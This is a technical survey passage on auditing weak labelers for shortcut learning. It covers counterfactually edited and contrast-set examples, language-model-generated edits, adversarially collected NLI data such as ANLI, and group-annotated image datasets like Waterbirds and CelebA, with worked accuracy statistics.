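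Who edits the examples also matters. The IMDb contrast set uses the same 488 test reviews, but experts edited them instead of crowdworkers. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 93.2% on the originals and 4.9 points lower on the crowdworkers' versions. The BERT model in the contrast-set experiment scored nearly the same on the originals but 9.6 points lower on the experts' versions. The experts' edits were therefore about twice as good at exposing errors, unless their labels were worse, which the check on human accuracy makes unlikely.

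The revised NLI pairs are particularly good for detecting one well-known shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis without using the premise. Kaushik and colleagues trained a model on hypotheses alone, and it got 69.0% of the original pairs right. On the pairs with revised premises it got 15.4%, below the 34.6% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

The score is so low because the edit doesn't change the model's input, so its answer stays the same. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revisions, and if it was wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of them. The expected accuracy is therefore (100% − 69.0%) / 2 = 15.5%, almost exactly what the model scored. An auditor can use the same formula to calculate what any labeler would score if it ignored the edited part. BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original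 pairs and 54.3% on the pairs with revised premises. It would have scored about 5% on the revised pairs if it had ignored the premise, so it was using the premise, though not reliably.

### Why revised examples help, and when they don't

The combination of original and revised examples is called *counterfactually augmented data*. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to explain why training on it should help. In the model, a label depends on one feature, which could stand for the words that express an opinion. A second feature, which could stand for genre, has no effect on the label but is correlated with the first because they share a cause. Regression gives the second feature zero weight if the first is measured perfectly, but some weight if the measurement is noisy, because the second feature then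 provides information about the first that the noise has hidden. Revising an example changes the first feature and leaves the second alone, which breaks the correlation and makes the second feature no longer useful.

The model predicts that noise in the words that determine the label should hurt most when a classifier moves to a new kind of text. The team tested this by replacing words in movie reviews with random ones. A linear classifier trained on the intact reviews scored 87.8% on movie reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the words that people had identified as expressing the sentiment lowered its score by about 11 points on movies and 29 on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered its score by about 10 points on movies but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. So people seem to pick out words whose meaning carries over to other settings.

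That still leaves the question of whether they pick out enough of them. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, study it with a similar linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relationship to the label never changes, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relationship to it may change at test time:

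$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

A complete edit reverses the label, changes all the robust features to match the new label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, the spurious features no longer predict the label, so regression gives them no weight. If the editor changes only some of the robust features, $x_{r1}$, and leaves the rest, $x_{r2}$, unchanged, then the features in $x_{r2}$ stay the same while the label changes, just as the spurious ones do. Regression therefore gives them no weight either, even though they are genuine evidence for the label.

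Whether this is worse than not editing at all depends on how much of the evidence the editor changed. Let $a = \|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ be the edited share, with the robust features' total $\|\mu_r\|^2$ equal to 1 and the spurious features equally strong. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from an ideal regression that uses all the robust features and nothing else, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. They prove a condition under which partial editing does more harm than good, and give it as $a < 0.767$. Working the errors out directly from the same definitions gives

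$$\text{no editing} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{partial editing} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

which are equal at $a = 1/2$, so the published threshold looks too high. The qualitative conclusion holds either way: if editors change only a minor part of the evidence, the learner would have been better off without their edits.

Joshi and He found the same pattern in real data. They sorted the revised SNLI pairs by type of edit and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 pairs at a time, half of them originals and half edits of a single type. They then tested it on several types of edit.

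| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Originals and insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Originals and word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one kind of edit improved performance on edits of that kind but reduced it on the other two kinds. Mixing more kinds of edit into a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI, which suggests that variety matters more than the number of edits.

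Test sets can have the same gap. If editors mostly insert and delete "not", a labeler that handles negation well will pass even if it ignores numbers. The contrast-set project dealt with this by recording the type of each edit, which can reveal large differences within one dataset. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that involves arithmetic, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step to the question, but 47.3 when it changed the order of events. (These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers.)

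Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Among SNLI pairs with a word like "not" in the hypothesis, contradiction was already the most common label, and adding the crowdworkers' revisions made it even more common. Models trained on the revisions did worse on MNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, scoring 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs. The revisions also made entailment more common among pairs with high word overlap, presumably because the easiest way to make a hypothesis follow from a premise is to reuse the premise's words. Models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the HANS counterexamples right.

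Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already compared the full revised dataset with ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, the model trained with the revised pairs did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. It did worse than both on a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis.

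Lack of variety is probably part of the explanation. Five versions of one example share most of their words, so the revised dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. Other work had found that writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one. If so, crowdsourced revisions have no obvious advantage as training data. Huang and colleagues still recommend editing for test sets, where experts can use it to target particular phenomena.

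These results are consistent with Kaushik et al.'s explanation. Both linear models imply that a learner will rely on what editors change and ignore what they leave alone, so revised examples are a doubtful way to repair a student's training data unless the edits are varied.

### Editors who guess the most likely story

Another problem arises when an edit depends on something that the text doesn't reveal. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) looks at edits that change a shortcut feature and keep the label, the reverse of what contrast sets usually do. Its example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful, which should depend on the review's content and not on whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers write in a positive tone if they liked the product and a negative tone if they didn't. The rest are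 sarcastic, and write in a positive tone if they disliked the product and a neutral tone if they liked it.

Suppose an editor has to rewrite a review with a positive tone as if the reviewer had felt the opposite way. The editor will assume the reviewer was sincere and write a negative version. If the reviewer was being sarcastic, the right version would have been neutral, but an editor who always assumes the most likely explanation will never write it. A classifier trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but can still treat neutral ones differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that such edits never constrain the classifier more than edits that consider every possible context, and can constrain it less.

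The paper has no experiment, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. But the same reasoning applies to test sets, because if editors write no neutral versions, no test item can show that a labeler mishandles them. The proposed remedy takes little effort: whoever assigns the edits can suggest contexts to the editors, including some less likely ones, instead of letting them guess.

### How often an edit should change the label

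Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that about half of the edits should change the label, rather than all of them. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label by itself. For example, "amazing" can appear in a scathing review. On this view, any word that appears significantly more often with one label than with the others is an artifact of how people collected the data.

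Whether such a link is detectable depends on the size of the dataset. If a word appears $n$ times in data with two equally common labels, and a fraction $\hat{p}$ of those examples have a given label, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 / n}}.$$

A word that appears with one label 55% of the time has $z = 1$ after 100 appearances, which could easily be due to chance, and $z = 10$ after 10,000, which is not. Collecting more data in the same way makes artifacts easier to detect but also easier for a model to learn.

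Gardner and colleagues then show that, under strong independence assumptions, editing removes an artifact from the edited examples only under one of two conditions. Either every edit flips every feature, which is unrealistic for text, or edits change the label half the time for each feature.

For example, suppose 100 reviews contain the word "romantic" and 70 of them are positive. If editors reverse the sentiment of all 100 and keep the word, 70 of the edited reviews will be negative, so the word will be as good a clue as before, but to negative sentiment. If they reverse the sentiment of a random half, 35 of the positive reviews will stay positive and 15 of the negative ones will become positive, leaving 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

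The contrast sets for IMDb and BoolQ support this. Every IMDb edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words linked to a label as the originals. In BoolQ, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly linked to the answer. Gardner and colleagues admit that no human editor could meet their independence assumptions, and they treat the result as a guideline.

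The theorem covers only the edited examples. In the invented case, if every edit reverses the label, the originals and edits together contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word "romantic". This balance is why the combined training set worked for Kaushik and colleagues, and it is also a reason to score a labeler on both versions of each item. A labeler that treats "romantic" as a sign of a positive review would score 70% on those originals, 30% on the edits and 50% overall.

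Including edits that leave the label unchanged would also expose a labeler that switches its label after any edit. Such a labeler can do well if every edit changes the correct label.

### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits far faster than people. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite hypotheses from the SNLI test set and got 3,000 edited pairs in 90 minutes. A person taking three minutes per pair would have needed 150 hours. ELECTRA-small, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 89.0% on the ordinary test set and 83.2% on the edited pairs.

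Lin takes the drop as a sign that the model relied on artifacts. But if an edit fails to change the correct label, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. If ELECTRA-small was really 89% accurate on the edited pairs too, a failure rate of about 7% among the edits would be enough to produce the entire drop. Lin checked a random 10% of the pairs by hand and found them good, but doesn't report an error rate, so failed edits could still explain the drop.

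A failure rate of 7% would not be unusual when models edit examples. For *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 native English speakers to label edits made by five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, under two prompting methods. The models succeeded in 42% to 73% of attempts to reverse the sentiment of movie reviews and 62% to 87% of attempts to change the topic of news articles. On SNLI, the success rate was 100% for every model and method, which is hard to reconcile with the raters' only moderate agreement on labels across the study.

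More recent edits have done better, at least on other tasks. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators found that 90% of machine-made edits damaged a paper's reasoning as intended, although only 79% were minimal. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a language model wrote changes in circumstances meant to reverse the right answer to a safety question. Annotators checked 88 of these changes and found that 83 reversed the answer.

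There is much less evidence about the opposite failure, where an edit meant to preserve the label changes it. *Automatic Reviewers* also used edits meant to leave a paper's soundness unchanged, but one author checked only ten of each type.

An edit can also leave an example with two defensible labels. In *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024) used a language model to change the topic of Yelp reviews, for example from service to price. GPT-4o, used as a judge, labeled 98% of the rewritten reviews as containing the new topic but only 45% as free of the old one. If these judgments are right, many of the rewritten reviews fit both labels, and a labeler that chose the old one would not have been wrong.

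Models can be poor judges of whether an edit succeeded. In the *Truth or Twist?* study, even the best judge model's estimate of the success rate differed from the human one by 23 points on average. Models fine-tuned on the task were among the worst judges, despite having the highest accuracy on ordinary examples. On SNLI, where people accepted every edit, the judges' estimates were between 14 and 62 points too low.

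Many studies count an edit as successful if it changes a classifier's answer. By that measure, the models tested on English NLI in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded only 43% to 51% of the time. Some of the remaining edits did fail, most often because the model copied text it should have changed. In others, the correct label may well have changed even though the classifier's answer did not. Newer methods, such as the one proposed in *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), give the language model repeated feedback so that more of its edits change the classifier's prediction. This makes sense for explaining what a classifier does, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit, because keeping only the edits that change the labeler's answer removes the items where the correct label changed but the labeler's answer did not.

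People therefore need to check at least some of the edits, especially those the labeler appears to get wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits fail to change the true label, and a labeler gives the truly correct answer 90% of the time. It will miss 95 of the 950 good items and be marked wrong on 45 of the 50 bad ones, so nearly a third of its apparent errors will come from the 5% of items that are bad.

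*Tampered ML* (2026) reports nearly the same proportion for a benchmark in which language models have to recognize machine-learning research designs with a deliberately planted flaw. Human validators with graduate training reviewed 79 items that the three strongest models had all missed, and judged only 52 (66%) to be valid.

Checking only the edited examples that the labeler got wrong would bias the result in its favor, because this would correct reference labels that unfairly lower its score but not those that unfairly raise it. A fairer check also includes a random sample of the examples it got right. Reviewers should label each example without seeing the label the edit was meant to produce.

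## Collecting examples that people write to fool a model

In *adversarial data collection*, people write whatever they like, see at once how a model labels it, and earn a bonus if the model is wrong. They can exploit a weakness without being able to describe it, whereas someone writing a template must first name a shortcut and someone editing a real example must decide what to change. The method can therefore find shortcuts that no researcher had in mind. Its drawback for an audit is that the examples show where one particular model fails, and that model is usually not the weak labeler.

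### How the Adversarial NLI rounds worked

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method over three rounds to collect ANLI, a dataset of about 169,000 NLI examples.

A writer gets a short passage as the premise and a target label, and has to write a hypothesis that fits the label. The writer then sees the probability that the model assigns to each label. If the model gets the example right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. In one example, the passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was "contradiction", and the writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted "entailment".

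When the model is wrong, the writer suggests a reason for the error, and two other people check the label. If they disagree, a third decides. Two of the three checkers labeled the weapons example "contradiction" and one chose "neutral", so it stayed in. The test sets contain only errors that passed this check. After each round, the team trained a new model on the collected examples and older NLI data, and writers then tried to fool the new model.

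| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI and MNLI | The same, FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and round 1 | The same and round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to guides |
| Examples | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
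| Confirmed errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

In rounds 2 and 3, the team trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random seeds and picked one at random each time, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

Confirmed errors were less than half as common in the later rounds as in the first. The rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text, since on Wikipedia passages it fell to 6.9%. Other people confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and only about half in the later rounds, so an auditor who trusted the writers' labels could report about twice as many errors as other people would accept.

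### The original scores

Random guessing would get 33% on each ANLI test set.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI (target in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, with FEVER and round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, with FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 (target in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
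| RoBERTa, with FEVER and all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

BERT scores 0% on the round 1 test set because the set was built from its errors. Training on examples from a round improved accuracy on that round, but even the last model in the table got fewer than half of the examples from rounds 2 and 3 right.

These scores are out of date. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues noted in *Dynabench* (2021) that GPT-3 did barely better than chance when given only a few solved examples. Phang, Chen and colleagues found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) that the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer pretrained model, beat chance on rounds 2 and 3 without training on any ANLI data. Large language models have since become very good at some other NLI datasets. *LOGicalThought* (2025) reports such high accuracy for Llama 3.3 and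 GPT-4o on contracts and biomedical text that these datasets may no longer separate strong models. Researchers still use ANLI to test small models. Ravuru and Srivastava included all three rounds in their 2026 tests of BERT and RoBERTa.

### Which kinds of reasoning defeated the models

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, looked at what the successful examples had in common. A linguistics expert spent several hundred hours tagging 3,200 of them, using 40 tags for types of inference. An example can have several tags, but it gets each one only if a person would need that kind of reasoning to find the right label.

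| What the example requires | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge or a sense of what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation, comparison and "and" or "or" | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| "Tricky" inferences from syntax, hints or wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |

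The share of examples that involve numbers fell in round 3, and the change of texts explains this better than the target model having learned from the earlier rounds. Williams and colleagues report a share of 39.7% for round 3's Wikipedia passages, which are full of dates. That is about the same as in the first two rounds. The share for fiction is 3.5%.

Models did worst on examples that depend on reference, such as recognizing that two names belong to the same person, though these were not among the most common types. A RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 41% on these examples, compared with 52% on examples involving numbers.

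The shares are approximate because they rest mainly on one person's judgment. For the version that Williams and colleagues published in 2022, a second expert retagged 300 examples and agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about the broad types and 91% about the narrow ones. The 91% figure is inflated because most narrow types are rare and the experts count as agreeing whenever neither uses a tag.

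### Whose errors the examples record

Comparing a weak labeler with its student on ANLI would be misleading, because the result depends on which model the writers were trying to fool in each round. BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on SNLI and MNLI, could plausibly serve as labeler and student. In the original results, RoBERTa scores four points higher than BERT on MNLI and almost 48 points higher on ANLI round 1, where writers were trying to fool BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, where writers were trying to fool RoBERTa models, RoBERTa scores 3.5 and 6.7 points lower than BERT. An auditor could therefore make either model look better by choosing the round.

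Phang and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider range of models. Most scored at chance on rounds 2 and 3, while RoBERTa scored well below chance. They caution that this is limited evidence, since BERT and RoBERTa were the only target models they could examine.

Phang and colleagues had much more data on a related method, in which an algorithm called AFLite filters an existing test set. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, then removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right. They repeated this with 18 models. When they filtered MNLI with the strongest one, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. Rankings changed with the choice of filtering model, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. Human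 annotators also agreed least on the examples that remained after filtering.

Phang and colleagues also found that the weakest models tended to do slightly better on sets that a stronger model had filtered. They suggest that weak models rely on easily learned shortcuts, so filtering with a weak model keeps the counterexamples to those shortcuts. A strong model labels the same counterexamples correctly, so filtering with it removes them. If this is right, a test set that targets a strong model will tend to lack the items that would expose a weak labeler.

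Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make a similar objection to adversarial test sets in general. These sets can leave out a skill that the target model has mastered, even if the task depends on it. They also point out that a new model can get a high score by making different errors instead of fewer. Suppose a target model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and a second model gets 150 wrong, including only 20 that the target missed. On a test set made of the target's 100 errors, the second model would score 80%, although it is less accurate on the full 1,000 items. Bowman and Dahl would prefer better ordinary test sets, with experts adding examples to fill the gaps.

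Their main example was Dynabench, a platform that extends the ANLI method to tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Kiela and colleagues, who built it, concede that adversarial examples can be unnatural and too closely tied to the target model. They propose targeting several models with different architectures, and testing on every past round as well as on ordinary data. The platform's scoring system, described in *Dynaboard* (2021), follows the testing proposal by scoring NLI models on SNLI, MNLI and all three ANLI rounds, and offers HANS as an extra test. Kiela and colleagues also concede that nobody can collect examples against models that don't exist yet, and assume that a varied group of current models will approximate future ones well enough. An auditor doesn't need that assumption, because the labeler already exists.

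Writers may also keep repeating a few tricks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether this happens over 20 rounds. They used ten passages, so that models could improve quickly, and compared three groups of writers. One worked without a model, one attacked a fixed model, and one attacked a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. Eight researchers then wrote a test set without a model.

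After the first four rounds, the ordinary examples were still the best training data. After 20 rounds, a model trained on the third group's examples made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary examples. It reached 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The third group's examples were also more varied, and their hypotheses revealed the label less often.

This answers the charge of narrowness well, at least for training data and over many rounds. It doesn't settle whether adversarial test sets are fair, because the researchers' test set wasn't adversarial. The improvement was also limited to the ten passages. On HANS, the models trained on each group's examples scored about the same as the model they started from, so 20 rounds of attacks seem to have taught them little about word overlap.

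### Putting the weak labeler in the loop

The obvious remedy is to have writers try to fool the weak labeler itself. On Dynabench, people who run a task can upload their own models for crowdworkers to fool (*Dynatask*, 2022). The auditor should leave the labeler unchanged throughout, since retraining it between rounds would produce a different labeler.

Giving writers items from the pool that the labeler will label probably helps. In Dynabench's sentiment project, writers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than those who started from scratch. Bowman and Dahl mention another project that paid extra for examples that avoided overused words and constructions. Such a bonus could discourage writers from repeating one trick.

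Round 1 of ANLI gives a rough idea of the work involved, if the labeler is about as easy to fool as BERT was. At 199 seconds each, writers would need about 17 hours to produce 300 confirmed errors. If checkers again confirm 62% of the apparent errors, at least two people would have to check each of nearly 500 examples. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of an ANLI example at about $1, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Wallace and colleagues also found that adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones.

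Some confirmed errors will be accidents that writers found through persistence. To separate these from systematic errors, the auditor can train a few more copies of the labeler from different random seeds and run them on the same items. In rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, where several copies took turns as the target, RoBERTa scored only 19% and 20%. The copies must have shared many of the weaknesses that writers found, since unrelated errors would not have lowered the score so far below chance.

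The labeler scores 0% on its confirmed errors by construction, so any student will do at least as well on this set, even if it has corrected only accidental errors. Comparing the student with the ceiling model is fairer, because the writers did not try to fool either one.

The *fooling rate*, the share of attempts that produce a confirmed error, doesn't measure the labeler's error rate, because writers don't choose items at random from the pool. Take the invented labeler from the first section, which got 6.7% of its pool wrong. A writer who hasn't noticed its shortcut and writes ordinary items will fool it about 5% of the time. One who has noticed and writes counterexamples will fool it about 90% of the time. With the same labeler and pool, the fooling rate is 13.5% if one writer in ten notices the shortcut and 47.5% if half of them do. Wallace and colleagues saw a milder version of this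 effect when the fooling rate for their fixed model varied between rounds because some workers were better at fooling it than others.

Fooling rates are more useful for comparing models. Despite their doubts about adversarial test sets, Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. An auditor choosing between two labelers could do the same if the writers testing each one were equally skilled, which random assignment would ensure.

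### From a failure to a shortcut

With templates, the auditor picks the shortcut, so a pattern of failures can be traced to it. ANLI shows that people writing examples to fool a model can also defeat a shortcut nobody asked them to attack. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI with only the hypotheses. It scored 62% on MNLI but between 29% and 33% on the three ANLI rounds, which is no better than guessing. The writers left new clues, though. When the training data also included ANLI, a model that saw only hypotheses scored between 43% and 50%, and on rounds 2 and 3 it came within three points of a model that also saw the passages.

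The disadvantage is that a failure doesn't show why the model failed. The melee weapons hypothesis shares most of its words with the passage, so the model may have relied on word overlap, or it may have missed the contrast between the two kinds of weapon. The writer's explanation only restates why the hypothesis is false. The expert's tags for this example include conjunction and factual knowledge, but these describe what a person needs to label it correctly, which may have nothing to do with the model's error.

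Small edits to an example can narrow down why the labeler got it wrong. In Dynabench's hate speech project, trained annotators made minimal changes that reversed the label for about half of the entries in the later rounds. To test for word overlap, an auditor could reword the weapons hypothesis so that it means the same but shares fewer words with the passage. If the labeler then gets it right, and similar rewording fixes other failures, the auditor has a shortcut to test with templates and a rule to run over the pool. If no failure of this kind turns up, the labeler may still use the shortcut, since the writers may not have thought to test for it.

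## Using images annotated by group

When a dataset records the suspected shortcut feature for every image, an auditor can compare a model's accuracy across groups without the work of writing counterexamples. Researchers have built several such image datasets, mostly to rank training methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts. An auditor of weak labels can borrow the design of these datasets but should treat the scores on them with more caution.

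### Four datasets and their shortcuts

Waterbirds is the dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, which serve as the shortcut. The birds come from CUB, a set of photographs with an outline of each bird, and the backgrounds from another dataset, Places. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. Every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background:

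| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on the two backgrounds, so the same classifier would do no better than guessing.

CelebA contains natural photographs of celebrities, annotated with features such as hair color and gender. Sagawa and colleagues used hair color (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%, show blond men. The team couldn't produce more photographs of blond men, so they kept the dataset's official test set instead of balancing it.

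BFFHQ, a set of face photographs from *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), has age as the label and gender as the shortcut. Nearly all the women are aged 10 to 29 and nearly all the men 40 to 59, with exceptions making up 0.5% of the training images. The test set contains only exceptions, because a biased classifier could still get the other images right, which would inflate its score. An ordinary network got 56.9% of the exceptions right. But without results on the other images for comparison, you can't tell from this score how many errors come from the shortcut and how many from the difficulty of judging age.

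In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and the shortcut is again the background. Liu and colleagues, who used ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and BFFHQ for weak-to-strong training, report a minority share of zero for ImageNet-9 and note that it has no clearly defined worst group. Xiao and colleagues instead compared versions of the same image. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from its own class (Mixed-Same) or from a random class (Mixed-Rand).

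### Average and worst-group accuracy

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

Here $\text{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues measured it for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also tested BERT on MNLI, where the shortcut was a negation word such as "never" in the hypothesis. With ordinary training, the results were:

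| Dataset | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The average accuracy for Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training set, although the test set is balanced. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training set, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

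These models reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group, so an auditor who scored a labeler on its own training images would have seen no problem.

Training length also made a large difference. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for one pass through the data instead of 300, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. An auditor should therefore test the exact model that will produce the weak labels, since another model with the same architecture and training data may behave very differently.

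### Why small groups give noisy scores

CUB's test split has 5,794 images. If the Waterbirds test set had the same proportions as the training set, only about 68 of those would show a waterbird on land. For a model that got 60% of them right, the 95% confidence interval would be

$$60\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{68}} \approx 60\% \pm 11.6 \text{ points},$$

or roughly 48% to 72%. The balanced test set has about 650 such images, which narrows the interval to 56% to 64%.

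Picking the lowest of several noisy scores also biases the result downward. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of four groups, and the auditor has 68 images from each. The lowest of the four scores will average about 86%, even though no group is harder than the others. An auditor can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which groups contradict the shortcut and reporting the scores for those groups.

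Scores also vary between training runs. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds five times. Worst-group accuracy averaged 74.9%, with a spread of 3.3 points. A difference of a few points between a labeler and its student could therefore be due to chance.

### Pasted objects and natural photographs

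When images are made by pasting objects onto backgrounds, an auditor can change the shortcut without changing anything else. In the standard Waterbirds test set, each bird appears only once, so one group could happen to contain harder birds. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a version in which every test bird appears in every group. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of each ImageNet-9 image, in which the object has the same pixels, position and size.

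The disadvantage is that pasting can itself cause errors. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original ImageNet-9 images correctly, 82.3% of the Mixed-Same images and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images. The drop of about 20 points from the original to the Mixed-Rand images overstates the effect of misleading backgrounds, because 14 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the right class. That leaves 6 points for the change of class. Xiao and colleagues found differences between the two pasted versions of 6 to 14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on images from the nine classes.

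Natural photographs avoid the errors that pasting introduces, but their group annotation may stand for several features. In CelebA, images labeled "male" also differ from the others in makeup and probably in hair length. Sagawa and colleagues tested how much the exact annotation matters using *group DRO*, a training method that minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. With strong regularization (a penalty that keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely), group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 37.8% to 86.7%. When they replaced the gender annotation with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant features, such as eyeglasses, worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%.

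In training, an annotation that merely correlates with the right one can give most of the same benefit, but the correlation makes it harder to tell why a labeler failed an audit. A labeler that does badly on blond men might be relying on makeup, hair length or something nobody has annotated.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports two faults in Waterbirds. Some landbirds were labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and some backgrounds already contained birds. The team corrected the labels and removed the images with extra birds. Ordinary training then gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported.

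The corrections probably caused only part of that rise. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% from ordinary training on groups of the original sizes, apparently without any corrections, so differences in training may have caused most of it.

*Peel, Don't Whack* traces the naming error to the original script, which searched for waterbird names anywhere in a species name, even inside other words. It matched "tern" in "Western", so it labeled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Any species with "Eastern" in its name would match too. Matching whole words lowers the share of waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%, which suggests that as many as 8% of the images labeled "waterbird" show landbirds.

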